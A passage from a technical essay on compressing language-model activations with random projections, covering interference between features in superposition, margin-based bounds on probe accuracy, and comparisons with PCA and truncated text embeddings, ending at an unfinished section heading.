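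Starting from an uncrowded layer makes little difference to interference after projection. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the average overlap at the bound to calculate interference in a toy network. When the network represents only slightly more features than it has dimensions, the variance of the interference is proportional to the number of excess features. With 50 features active, a layer of width 4,096 that represents 4,196 features could have interference as low as 0.017, about a sixth of the value in the running example. In 512 dimensions, the minimum for those 4,196 features is 0.293, compared with 0.311 for 65,536 features. Once m is several times r, the number of features has little effect on the minimum.

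The bounds so far apply to a readout that uses the feature's own direction. Shi and colleagues also bound all linear readouts. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, a linear readout can account for at most d/m of the variance, averaged over all features. In the example, this limit is 6.3% for the layer and 0.8% for the sketch.

These percentages are poor, despite a signal of 1 and interference of only 0.110, because each feature is present in only about one input in 1,300, while the interference is present in every input. A linear readout can therefore show clearly that a feature is present and still estimate its value poorly over all inputs. For a tight frame, the best linear readout is the ordinary one multiplied by d/m. This reduces the average error by shrinking every reading towards zero by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to interference doesn't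 improve.

Nonlinear decoders can avoid these limits. Once a decoder has identified some of the active features, it can subtract their contributions before reading the others, which a fixed inner product can't do.

### Typical and worst-case overlap

The typical overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d, or 0.016 in the example. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a larger value because it bounds the error for all pairs at once. Solving r = 8 ln n/ε² for the error, with m features in d dimensions, gives √(8 ln m/d), or 0.147, which is about nine times the typical overlap. Even the worst of the two billion pairs in the example overlaps by only about 0.10, so treating the bound as the typical overlap greatly overestimates interference.

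Mistakenly using 0.147 as the typical noise from each active feature would give 50 of them a combined standard deviation of 1.04, larger than the signal. The layer could then support at most 46 active features, so the running example would be unreadable even before sketching. The same estimate would allow fewer than three active features in a layer with 100 features and 100 dimensions, although perpendicular directions would allow all 100 to be active without interference. With the correct typical overlap, the interference in the example has a standard deviation of 0.110, and the noise reaches the size of the signal only when about 4,096 features are active.

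The logarithm is needed when a result must hold for all features at once, such as when reading all 65,536 without any false alarms. It accounts for the largest error among those readings, but it still shouldn't multiply the typical contribution of each active feature.

Worst cases can also come from which features are active. Suppose the 50 features whose directions overlap most with aᵢ are active together. In the original layer, the reading for feature i is then about 2.7, although the feature is absent. In the sketch, activating the 50 features that overlap most with feature i after projection gives a reading of about 7.6. This method therefore fails on the worst inputs even in the original layer, and in both the layer and the sketch it relies on such combinations being rare.

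Guaranteeing low interference for every combination of active features therefore requires a large width. If the coherence is μ, interference from k features with values of at most 1 can't exceed kμ. To keep this bound below 0.5, k can be at most 33 in the layer and 11 in the sketch, even for a dictionary that reaches the Welch bound. These limits apply to proofs that use coherence alone, but Garg and colleagues' bound on the required width, which grows nearly as k², holds for any linear readout. Vompa's result needs a width proportional only to k log m, because it concerns one fixed set of active features and a dictionary drawn independently of that set.

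Carefully designing the feature directions can reduce the worst overlap much more than the average one. *Restricted isometric compression of sparse datasets into low-dimensional varieties* (2024) mentions known d by d² complex matrices with a coherence of 1/√d. At a width near 4,096, these provide almost 17 million directions with no overlap above about 1/64. Randomly projecting them to a sketch of 512 numbers mostly destroys this advantage, because it adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.041 to the overlap of every pair. Among 65,536 such directions, the largest overlap in the sketch would again be about a quarter.

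Projection can similarly undo structure that a network learned in training. Suppose 50 features often occur together, and training has placed their directions at right angles to one another. When all 50 are active, they don't interfere with each other's readings in the layer. After projection with orthonormal rows, each receives interference of about 0.29, nearly as much as if the directions had been random. S doesn't depend on the dictionary, so it can't selectively preserve the right angles between features that often occur together.

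Some overlap is useful, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that interference behaves like noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated. When features are strongly correlated, their directions can be arranged so that interference reinforces the signal. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. A random projection preserves this overlap on average, so the reinforcement remains, but the reading still includes noise from everything else in the activation.

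Rauhut and colleagues proved a worst-case counterpart of the variance formula. They measure how far a dictionary can distort squared length by the smallest δ for which |Ax|² stays between (1 − δ)|x|² and (1 + δ)|x|² for every x with at most k nonzero entries. If the dictionary has distortion δ_A and the random projection contributes δ_S, then with high probability

distortion of SA ≤ δ_A + δ_S + δ_Aδ_S

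The two distortions again roughly add, as 1/d and 1/r do for the Gaussian matrix. Their proof requires r of order k log(m/k)/δ_S². With the constants they give, the required r exceeds 8,000 in the example for any δ_S below 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a sketch of 512 numbers. They say the constants are probably not optimal.

### How much width a layer can spare

Suppose a reader can tolerate interference with a standard deviation of τ. With orthonormal rows, the sketch needs

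r ≥ k/τ²

For τ = 0.25 and 50 active features, r must be at least 800. The layer has 4,096 dimensions, so it can shrink by a factor of about five, called its slack, before the readings become too noisy. A plain Gaussian sketch needs 995 numbers to meet the same limit, unless the reader corrects its rows afterwards.

If 256 features are active instead of 50, the interference in the original layer is exactly 0.25, the most this tolerance allows, so any compression makes the readings too noisy. In a sketch of 512 numbers, the interference would be 0.71. Rauhut and colleagues remark that if the complete signal doesn't reveal which features are active, one can't expect to find them from less information.

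Trained layers may have little slack. In the toy network of *Emergent phases of superposition*, with independent and rarely active features of equal importance, representing a few more features than dimensions always reduces the loss. Training therefore favors filling spare room with any additional features the network can use. But the network may need to read many features at once, which requires a much lower τ than reading one. For an absent feature in the running example, a threshold of 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations away in the layer and 1.6 in the sketch. The layer could be nearly full for the network's own computation and still have slack for detecting a single feature with some errors.

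The slack of a real layer is hard to measure because nobody knows how many features are active in it. Training an SAE often doesn't reveal this number, because the person training it often chooses the number in advance. Heap and colleagues set it to 32 in their main experiments on trained models, as did Vompa. If 32 were the true number and the features were equally strong, a sketch of 512 numbers would have interference of 0.25. With twice as many active features, the interference would be 0.35. If the features differed in strength, the weaker ones would be even harder to read.

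## Detecting one known feature: margin against dimension

In the running example, the reading for one feature in a sketch of 512 numbers has a signal of 1 and interference of 0.313. That calculation assumed random feature directions. An older result from learning theory covers the same question without this assumption and depends on a single property of the data, the margin.

### The margin theorem

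Suppose each activation h has a label, +1 if some property is present and −1 if it is absent. A linear probe is a vector w of length 1 that predicts the label from the sign of ⟨w, h⟩. The data have margin g if some w satisfies

label × ⟨w, h⟩/|h| ≥ g

for every activation. The left side is, up to sign, the cosine of the angle between w and h. A margin of g therefore means that every activation lies on the correct side of the hyperplane, at a distance of at least g times its own length.

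Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, showed that the number of examples needed to learn a concept with a large margin doesn't depend on the number of attributes in the data. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, gives the version relevant to sketches, citing proofs by Arriaga and Vempala and by himself with Balcan and Vempala. If the data have margin g, a random projection to r dimensions, with r of order (1/g²) log(1/(εδ)), will with probability at least 1 − δ leave all but a fraction ε of them separable at margin g/2. The required r doesn't depend on the width of the layer or the number of activations.

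For a Gaussian S, the argument is short. The probe for the sketch can simply be Sw. Take one activation with label +1 and cosine g to w, and scale it to length 1. It equals gw + √(1 − g²)u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w, so its reading from the sketch is

⟨Sw, Sh⟩ = g|Sw|² + √(1 − g²)⟨Sw, Su⟩

The vectors Sw and Su are independent. Once Sw is fixed, the last inner product is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance |Sw|²/r. The reading has the wrong sign only if this noise outweighs the first term, and averaging over the possible lengths of Sw gives

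P(wrong sign) ≤ ½(1 − g²)^(r/2) ≤ ½exp(−rg²/2)

Activations further from the hyperplane are safer still, so the expected fraction of errors is no larger than this. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the fraction exceeds ε is at most its expected value divided by ε. A sketch dimension of

r ≥ (2/g²) ln(1/(2εδ))

is therefore enough to keep all but a fraction ε of the activations on the correct side. Keeping a margin of g/2 as well costs a constant factor.

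The argument allows a few activations to end up on the wrong side, so it needs no union bound and therefore no logarithm of the number of activations.

### The margin of a feature in superposition

Let feature i have value 1 when present and 0 when absent, with about k features active in total. Ignoring interference in the layer, its readings are 1 and 0, and a threshold halfway between them is ½ away from both. The activation is a sum of k nearly perpendicular unit vectors, so its length is about √k. Hence

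g ≈ 1/(2√k)

and 1/g² is about 4k. With 50 active features, the margin is 0.071 and 1/g² is 200. The number of features that the layer could represent doesn't matter, only the number active at once.

The theorem uses hyperplanes through the origin, but the hyperplane here has a threshold of ½. Appending the same constant to every activation turns the threshold into one more weight. With the best choice of constant, the margin becomes 1/(2√k + 1), or 0.066 in the example, so it changes little. Interference also puts some activations closer to the hyperplane than the formula gives, but Blum's definitions allow a fraction of exceptions.

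A weaker feature needs a longer sketch. If its value is x instead of 1, 1/g² becomes 4k/x², so a feature at half strength needs four times as many dimensions. Rescaling the activations doesn't help. RMSNorm, which many language models use to bring every activation to the same length, multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, as Vompa points out.

The margin also determines how well a typical sketch performs. With orthonormal rows, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/r), so the readings for "present" and "absent" are √(r/k) standard deviations apart. In terms of the margin,

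separation = 2g√r

A common summary of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen input without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If the readings with and without the feature follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

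| Numbers kept | Separation | AUROC | Errors at a threshold of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 512 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| 1,082 | 4.7 | 0.9995 | 1% |
| 4,096 (the full layer) | 9.1 | about 1 | 0.0003% |

The first row shows that the AUROC reaches 0.92 when the dimension is 1/g². The theorem is much more conservative. By the formula above, guaranteeing at most 1% errors with 99% confidence takes about 3,400 numbers, while about 1,080 are enough for 1% errors on average.

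At the other extreme, a sketch of one number still carries some information about the feature. Blum shows that projecting the data onto a random line and splitting it at zero gives an expected error of at most ½ − g/π, or 47.7% in the example, provided the line points to the correct side. Boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one, can start from predictors this weak.

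Even with an AUROC of 0.99, a probe can give many false alarms when the feature is present in only about one input in 1,300. At a threshold of ½, a probe on a sketch of 512 numbers gives about 72 false alarms for every input that contains the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to 0.9, but the probe then misses half the occurrences. On the full layer, a threshold of ½ avoids both problems, with only one false alarm for every 250 or so occurrences. A sketch of this size is therefore better suited to comparing how often a feature occurs in two large sets of inputs than to flagging individual inputs.

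### Nearly parallel features

Telling two related features apart can be much harder than detecting either. Suppose that exactly one of two features is active, together with about k others, and that their directions have cosine c. The best probe points along a₁ − a₂, a vector of length √(2(1 − c)). Each case lies at half that distance from the hyperplane, so the margin is √((1 − c)/(2k)) and

1/g² = 2k/(1 − c)

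The following values are for 50 active features.

| Cosine c | 1/g² | AUROC, full layer | AUROC, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 200 | about 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 500 | about 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Random projection preserves distances to within a small relative error, so the difference between the two directions, a₁ − a₂, keeps its length to within about 3%, however short it is. For c = 0.95, that length stays at about 0.32, while the interference from the other active features grows by a factor of √8.

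The sketch can still show clearly that one of the pair is active. A probe along a₁ + a₂ gives a signal of 0.99 for either feature, nearly as strong as for a single feature. If the layer represents "Christmas" and "December" by directions with a cosine of 0.95, a probe on a sketch of 512 numbers detects the pair with an AUROC of about 0.99 but distinguishes the two features with an AUROC of only 0.76. Allowing both to be active and looking for one while ignoring the other doesn't help, because a probe perpendicular to a₂ has a signal of √(1 − c²) for the first feature, or 0.31, almost the same as before.

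### Margins that don't survive

The theorem holds only because the definition of the margin divides by the length of each activation. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) gives a counterexample for margins measured as plain distances. Two positive points lie at (−b, 1) and (b, 1), and two negative points lie at (−b, −1) and (b, −1). The horizontal axis separates them with a distance of 1 on each side, whatever b is. When the four points are projected onto a random line, they stay separable only if the line is close enough to vertical, which happens with probability (2/π)arctan(1/b). This is 50% for b = 1, 6% for b = 10 and 0.6% for b = 100.

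The normalised margin, 1/√(1 + b²), falls along with this probability. In an activation, the other active features correspond to the horizontal coordinate. At full width, a good probe's output doesn't depend on them, but a random projection mixes them into every number of the sketch.

In the same 2012 paper, Shi and colleagues object that the earlier theorem would need infinitely many dimensions to guarantee zero errors, since log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε approaches 0. This is true for a continuous distribution. For a finite set of N activations, though, any error rate below 1/N means no errors at all, so a logarithm of N is enough. Their own theorem has this form. It requires

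r > 12/(3ε² − 2ε³) × ln(6N/δ)

and guarantees a margin of at least ((1 + ε)g − 2ε)/(1 − ε), in the corrected version from the errata. For a million activations, g = 0.071 and δ = 1%, this guarantee becomes positive only at about 62,000 dimensions, fifteen times the width of the layer. The simpler bound derived above gives about 7,100, which is still more than the layer has. Nobody should expect a sketch to separate a million activations without a single error when the margin is this small.

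Shi and colleagues also withdraw a claim about angles in the errata. In simulations, they had found that projection preserved cosines of 0.827 and 0.527 well, but not cosines of −0.062 and −0.0165, and they concluded that projection fails to preserve obtuse angles. They now acknowledge that the relative distortion is large whenever the angle is close to 90°, on either side. The sign of the cosine doesn't matter, because replacing h by −h turns an obtuse angle into an acute one and changes nothing else. The angles between an activation and its features in superposition are always in this range. With 50 active features, each angle is about 82°.

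*Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) quantifies how much tolerating errors reduces the dimension needed. If every probe in a collection must classify every input correctly, the standard argument multiplies 1/g² by the logarithm of the product of the number of probes and the number of inputs. If each probe may err on an additional fraction η of the inputs, on average over random projections, log(1/η) replaces that logarithm. This second bound holds even for infinitely many probes and inputs. A single random S can therefore serve all 65,536 features with the same expected error for each, though any particular S will have larger errors on some features than on others.

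### How small a general-purpose sketch can be

Daniely, Lazic and colleagues (2016) prove in *Sketching and Neural Networks* that a sketch serving many features can't use far fewer than 1/g² dimensions if the readouts are linear.

In the terms used here, one map turns every set of at most k active features into r numbers, and another turns each feature into a readout vector. Both maps may be random and nonlinear. For each set and each feature, the sign of the inner product must correctly indicate whether the feature is in the set, with probability at least 9/10. Daniely and colleagues show that r must then be at least a constant times k. Since 1/g² is 4k, the margin theorem has the right order. (Their statement exchanges the roles of data and probes, which changes nothing because both maps are arbitrary.)

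The proof is simplest when no errors are allowed. Any of the 2ᵏ subsets of k features can be active, so the sketches must divide the k readout vectors into "present" and "absent" in all 2ᵏ ways. Hyperplanes through the origin of an r-dimensional space can do this for at most r vectors, so r is at least k. To allow for errors, Daniely and colleagues choose exponentially many subsets, each differing from every other in at least a quarter of the k features, so errors in a tenth of the answers can't make most of these subsets look alike.

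Nonlinear readouts matter more for properties made up of many features. Suppose a hundred features stand for different animals, and we want to detect whether the text mentions any of them. A linear probe has to add up all hundred directions, so it also adds up the interference in all hundred readings. For s features, its margin g is 1/(2√(sk)), so 1/g² is 4sk, or 20,000 for s = 100 and k = 50. Daniely and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of s ReLUs can compute such a sum from a Gaussian sketch of 4k log(s/δ) numbers, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same s and k, with δ = 1%, this is about 1,840 numbers. A ReLU can suppress small interference in each reading before the network adds the readings together.

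Another test used artificial data with 10,000 features, 50 of them active in each example. The targets were weighted sums of relevant features plus a little noise, so a linear model would have been ideal on the original data. On sketches made by hashing, a small network predicted the targets notably better than a linear model did. On Gaussian sketches, the network's squared error fell from 0.089 with 1,000 numbers per sketch to 0.029 with 3,000.

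These results assume that the properties are features, or simple combinations of features, in a sparse representation. Arbitrary collections of properties generally need far more dimensions and allow only far smaller margins. In *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) consider n inputs and n yes-or-no properties of them. They look for a single map into r dimensions under which each property has a hyperplane separating its "yes" inputs from its "no" inputs. Giving each input its own dimension always works, with r = n and a margin of order 1/√n. They prove that for most collections, neither the dimension nor the margin can be improved much.

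This remains true for collections with a small VC dimension, the usual measure of complexity in learning theory. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the properties can label in all possible ways. For most collections with a VC dimension below 20, r must grow faster than about n^0.9. The proof counts tables of n inputs by n properties. Points and hyperplanes in r dimensions can produce only about n^(cnr) different tables, for some constant c. Unless r is large, this is far fewer than the number of tables with a small VC dimension. The margin is limited in a similar way, even in a space of unlimited dimension.

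Ben-David and colleagues allow errors only on a fraction of the inputs that shrinks as n grows. Kamath and colleagues instead allow a constant fraction. They show that for any fixed distribution of inputs and any fixed error rate, a number of dimensions that depends only on the VC dimension is enough, however many properties there are. This number grows exponentially with the VC dimension. The map also depends on the properties and the distribution, so the result is little help to someone who must choose S before knowing either.

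An engineer who stores sketches to probe them later for new properties therefore relies on how the layer represents features. The margin of 1/(2√k) exists because the layer already gives each feature its own direction and keeps few of them active. A new property that corresponds to a feature, or to a small group of features, also has a usable margin. Most conceivable properties of the inputs would not have one in any space of moderate dimension. Ben-David and colleagues add that many of the collections studied in learning theory are exceptions and fit into exponentially fewer dimensions than the majority, so their result rules out only a universal method.

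### Signal against noise

The margin compares the signal with the length of the activation, but a full-width probe is affected only by the noise along its own direction, which can be a tiny part of the activation. Data can therefore stay separable after projection, as the theorem guarantees, but become much less clearly separated.

Isotropic noise, which has the same variance σ² in every direction, shows the effect most simply. At full width, a unit feature has a separation of 1/σ. A projection with orthonormal rows, rescaled to preserve lengths on average, leaves the signal at about 1 but raises the noise variance in each direction to σ²d/r. The separation becomes

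√(r/d)/σ

In the example, every separation falls by a factor of √8, or 2.83, whether it was large or small to begin with.

Such noise adds to the interference from other features. Vompa describes the two as sharing a budget, because their variances add and only the total has to stay below the tolerance. If noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reading in the layer, it contributes 0.28 in a sketch of 512 numbers. Combined with the interference of 0.313, this reduces the separation from 3.2 to 2.4 and the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95.

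The loss can be greater than √(r/d) when a full-width probe works by avoiding noise. Suppose the activation has a standard deviation of 1 along each of several loud directions and 0.1 along all others. The feature's direction is perpendicular to the loud ones, so its separation at full width is 10 regardless of how many there are. After projection, the loud directions are no longer perpendicular to it.

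We can get a probe for the sketches by projecting the existing probe w to Sw, as in the proof of the margin theorem, or by training a new probe on labelled sketches. A new probe can reduce its overlap with the loud directions as they appear in the sketch. The table gives the separation for each method, assuming that S has orthonormal rows and that there is enough training data for the new probe to be the best linear one.

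| Loud directions | Full layer | Projected probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.75 | about 1.0 |

With a hundred loud directions, retraining recovers most of the separation lost by projecting the probe, because the sketch has 412 other dimensions. With a thousand, the loud directions fill all 512 dimensions, so no linear probe can avoid them, and the separation falls by a factor of ten instead of 2.83. The margin theorem does not show the difference between the two methods, because its proof uses only the projected probe.

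In the running example, retraining the probe would gain almost nothing. Interference from randomly arranged features is nearly the same in all directions, so a new probe has no especially noisy directions to avoid and could only correct the uneven stretching of a Gaussian S. In real activations, interference probably varies more with direction, so testing only projected probes is a poor way to measure what the sketches contain.

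Retraining doesn't always require new labels. The best linear probe for two classes with the same noise is the difference between the class averages, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Someone who kept the full-width averages can project their difference with S and estimate the covariance matrix from unlabelled sketches. This gives the same probe as unlimited labelled sketches would, up to a scale factor. Projecting w doesn't give this probe, because w contains the inverse of the full-width covariance, which is the wrong correction for the sketch.

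A full-width probe trained with attention to the margin doesn't need eight times as many labels as a sketch probe just because it has eight times as many weights. Blum cites a classic result that the Perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake, makes at most 1/g² mistakes on any sequence of examples with margin g, in any number of dimensions. At a margin of 0.071, the limit is about 200 mistakes, whether the activations have 4,096 numbers or a million.

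## Random projections compared with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes a sketching matrix from the activations instead of drawing one at random. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then finds the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and no other r directions keep more of the variance than the first r.

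A random projection with orthonormal rows treats all directions alike, so before the rescaling that restores lengths, it keeps about r/d of any vector's squared length. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with layers 3,584 wide. They recorded activations for the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and took the difference between each pair of translations. Random subspaces of 10, 20 and 100 dimensions contained on average 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.76% of the squared length of these differences, close to the r/d values of 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.79%. Subspaces of the same sizes fitted with a form of PCA contained 47.9%, 56.5% and 74.0%.

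### Rare features and frequent concepts

PCA ranks directions by variance, and a rare feature adds very little. A feature present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.00076 in the running example. An equally strong feature present in half of all inputs has variance 0.25, about 330 times as much. The rare feature would have to be 18 times as strong to match it.

Suppose we add 64 loud directions to the running example, each with a standard deviation of 4, so that they account for 95% of the variance. PCA with 64 components keeps exactly these directions. A feature direction unrelated to them keeps 64/4,096 of its squared length, or about 1.6%. A feature direction perpendicular to all of them is lost completely, though this removes less than 0.0001% of the variance.

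A random projection to 64 dimensions also keeps only 1.6% of the feature's squared length. But it keeps only 1.6% of the noise too, whereas PCA keeps the 95% of the noise that lies in the highest-variance directions. The table compares the separation that remains after each method, assuming orthonormal rows and the best linear probe for each sketch. The frequent concept lies along one of the high-variance directions, with value 4 in half the inputs and −4 in the other half.

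| Numbers kept | Rare feature, PCA | Rare feature, random | Frequent concept, PCA | Frequent concept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 72 | 4.1 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 72 | 24 |
| 4,096 (the full layer) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 72 | 72 |

For the frequent concept, PCA is much better at both sizes. For the rare feature, random projection is better at 64 numbers, but its separation of 0.5 gives an AUROC of only 0.64, so neither sketch is much use. At 512 numbers, the two methods are equally good for the rare feature. After capturing the high-variance directions, PCA has 448 components left, and the remaining variance is spread so evenly that these components are about as good as random ones for any given feature. If the remaining variance were uneven, PCA would still lose features in the lowest-variance directions.

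Without the loud directions, the variance in the running example is spread almost evenly across directions. PCA to 512 dimensions would keep about 18% of it, compared with 12.5% for a random projection, because random feature directions crowd together slightly more in some parts of the space than in others. The extra variance doesn't make a typical feature easier to read, because the components that contain more of its direction also contain proportionally more interference. The standard deviation of the interference is 0.31 times the signal with either method. When the spectrum is this even, estimating a covariance matrix for PCA brings no benefit.

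### Probes fitted after PCA

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) reduced activations to 64 principal components before fitting probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from sincere ones. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, and two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. On last-token activations, trained linear probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and about 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit ones.

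Yao and colleagues compared a probe on 64 components with the same probe on the full-width activations, and the AUROC changed by less than one percentage point. They made this comparison only for the simplest probe, which scores each activation along the difference between the two class averages. A trained probe can also use the low-variance directions that the reduction discards, so the reduction might have lowered its AUROC more.

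Yao and colleagues also argue that the later components are unlikely to add much, since the 64th already explains well under 1% of the variance. But thousands of components follow it, and together they could explain much of the variance. Even if they explained little, they could still matter, since in the example above 5% of the variance contains nearly all the information about the rare features. The reduction was probably harmless for rhetorical questions because they are common, making up about half the questions in the Twitter data and nearly two thirds in the Reddit data. It may even have helped, since the Reddit training set has only 384 examples, and thousands of weights would otherwise have to be fitted to them.

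Fitted components are harder to compare across datasets than random ones. Yao and colleagues computed a separate PCA for each of two datasets, and the corresponding components had an average cosine close to zero. To compare probes, they first had to convert the weights back to the full width. This conversion is easy to do exactly, but it gives zero weight to every direction outside the 64 components. If they had used a random S fixed in advance, all the probes would already have been in the same space.

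Retained variance was a poor guide to what probes could read in *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The task was to find the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree, and the probes predicted each node's depth and the distance between pairs of nodes from a model's activations. Dawes and colleagues kept ten principal components, which explained about 90% of the variance in most layers. Keeping 50 in the 14-billion-parameter model substantially raised the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values. The components that explained the last 10% of the variance therefore contained much of what a probe could read about the tree.

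Dawes and colleagues nevertheless kept to ten components because of a second experiment, in which they deleted the subspace found by the probes and measured how much the model's outputs changed. Deleting it had a much smaller effect when the probes had used 50 components. They conclude that the larger subspace mixes task-relevant structure with noise. Ten components may therefore be a good choice for studying what the model uses, but too few to record everything that might later be worth reading.

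A few coordinates with extreme values can also produce a high share of explained variance. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that a handful of components explained 90% to 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, the same layers where a few coordinates had extreme values. Linear probes for grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, stayed accurate in those layers, but they used all the coordinates, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the top components would have been enough.

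### Removing a few dimensions is a weaker test

Punglia and colleagues also tested whether a probe could still identify the language after they removed a ten-dimensional subspace from the activations. They computed the subspace from differences between the languages' average activations, computed it by PCA without language labels, or chose it at random. For each kind of subspace, they tested a frozen probe, trained on the original activations, and a retrained probe, trained on activations with the subspace removed. The tests used 250 problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

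| Subspace removed | Frozen probe, three models | Frozen probe, R1-Distill-7B | Retrained probe, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language averages | 24–36% | 95% | 100% |
| Ordinary PCA | 19–36% | 99% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Guessing gives about 9%. The retrained figures are rounded.)

Removing fitted directions greatly reduced the frozen probe's accuracy in three of the four models. Retraining restored it, and no retrained probe fell below 99.7% at any layer, subspace size or removal strength that Punglia and colleagues tested. Information about the language must therefore also exist outside the removed directions. Removing a subspace found by ordinary PCA lowered the frozen probe's accuracy about as much as removing one built from language labels. This suggests that language accounts for much of the variance along the top principal components in these models, and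 so PCA preserves it well.

The 100% in the random row is much less informative than it looks, because deleting ten random dimensions from 3,584 leaves 99.7% of the squared length of a typical direction and 3,574 dimensions from which to read the property. Even deleting a hundred leaves 97% of the squared length. A sketch keeps only the small subspace, so a property that easily survives the deletion can be unreadable in the sketch. If noise is equal in all directions, deleting ten random dimensions would reduce the separation by about 0.1%, while projecting onto those ten would reduce it by about 95%.

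Removing random directions can hurt a model's performance. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) tested models that embed images and texts in the same space. Losing random directions generally made these models worse at classifying photographs, while losing the same number of directions that the study had identified as noise had no effect. One model instead improved slightly when it lost random directions. The models classified each image by comparing it directly with the text of the class names, so no probe could adapt to the loss. Using the data to choose which directions to remove worked better here because the noise could be discarded first.

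### Random directions and truncated embeddings

A direct test of a sketch would project a language model's activations to a few hundred random dimensions and refit probes there. Such published tests seem very rare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for a direction that distinguishes evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, has the nearest control for activations. Projecting the activations onto one random direction gave an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models, compared with at least 0.7 for the fitted direction.

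Random directions would average an AUROC of 0.5 here even if they carried a lot of information, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random generator is equally likely to draw either direction. The narrow spread around 0.5, however, shows that a single random direction is nearly useless for this task without refitting. Under the margin theorem, one random projection should give only a slight advantage over guessing, so the result is compatible with good performance from several hundred projections.

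More evidence exists for text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. The simplest way to shorten an embedding is to truncate it, keeping only its first r coordinates. This acts like a random projection if the features have no particular alignment with the coordinate axes. Matryoshka representation learning breaks this condition by training a model to make the first coordinates useful on their own. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three such models on Wikipedia and arXiv texts. Texts with similar embeddings shared a topic more often when the embeddings kept their first coordinates than when they kept the same number of last or shuffled ones. Results from truncating these models therefore overestimate how much a random projection would preserve.

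The model gte-Qwen2 produces embeddings with 3,584 coordinates and has had no Matryoshka training. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that cutting its embeddings to 128 coordinates reduced classification scores by only about 0.8 points. Cutting them to 512 coordinates reduced scores by about 1.5 points in retrieval, the task of finding documents that answer a query. Takeshita and colleagues found that deleting up to half the coordinates at random also did little harm to either task. Random deletion is closer to a blind projection, but a mild one, because keeping half the dimensions reduces the separation by a factor of only √2 when noise is even.

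Retrieval degrades more when the compression is severe. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that five models kept 94% to 98% of their original retrieval score on patent searches when truncated to 512 coordinates, but between 62.5% and 80.4% when truncated to 64. Retrieval depends on small differences in similarity between the right document and near matches. In a random projection to 64 numbers, the typical error in the inner product of two unrelated unit vectors is 0.125.

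*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) compares truncation with PCA, and also tests rounding each number to a few bits. Before rounding, the researchers rotated the principal components randomly, which spreads the variance evenly over the numbers without discarding anything. The scores below for gte-Qwen2 are percentages of the score with the complete embedding.

| Task and storage limit | Truncation | PCA |
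|---|---|---|
| Classification, 0.01% of the original storage | 93.2 | 99.5 |
| Retrieval, 0.01% | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Retrieval, 0.1% | 48.0 | 52.1 |
| Retrieval, 1% | 96.0 | 95.3 |

The 99.5% in the first row came from two four-bit numbers. This is less surprising given that most of the classification tasks concerned the sentiment of reviews or the toxicity of comments, gte-Qwen2 received an instruction for each dataset, and Kisako and colleagues fitted a new PCA to each dataset. In a collection of film reviews embedded for sentiment, the largest principal component probably has a lot to do with sentiment. The same eight bits are almost useless for retrieval, and PCA no longer has an advantage in retrieval with 1% of the storage.

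These results suggest that frequent, prominent properties survive strong compression. They provide little evidence that a feature present in one input in a thousand would also survive, because none of the tasks isolates such a feature.

### Projecting upwards

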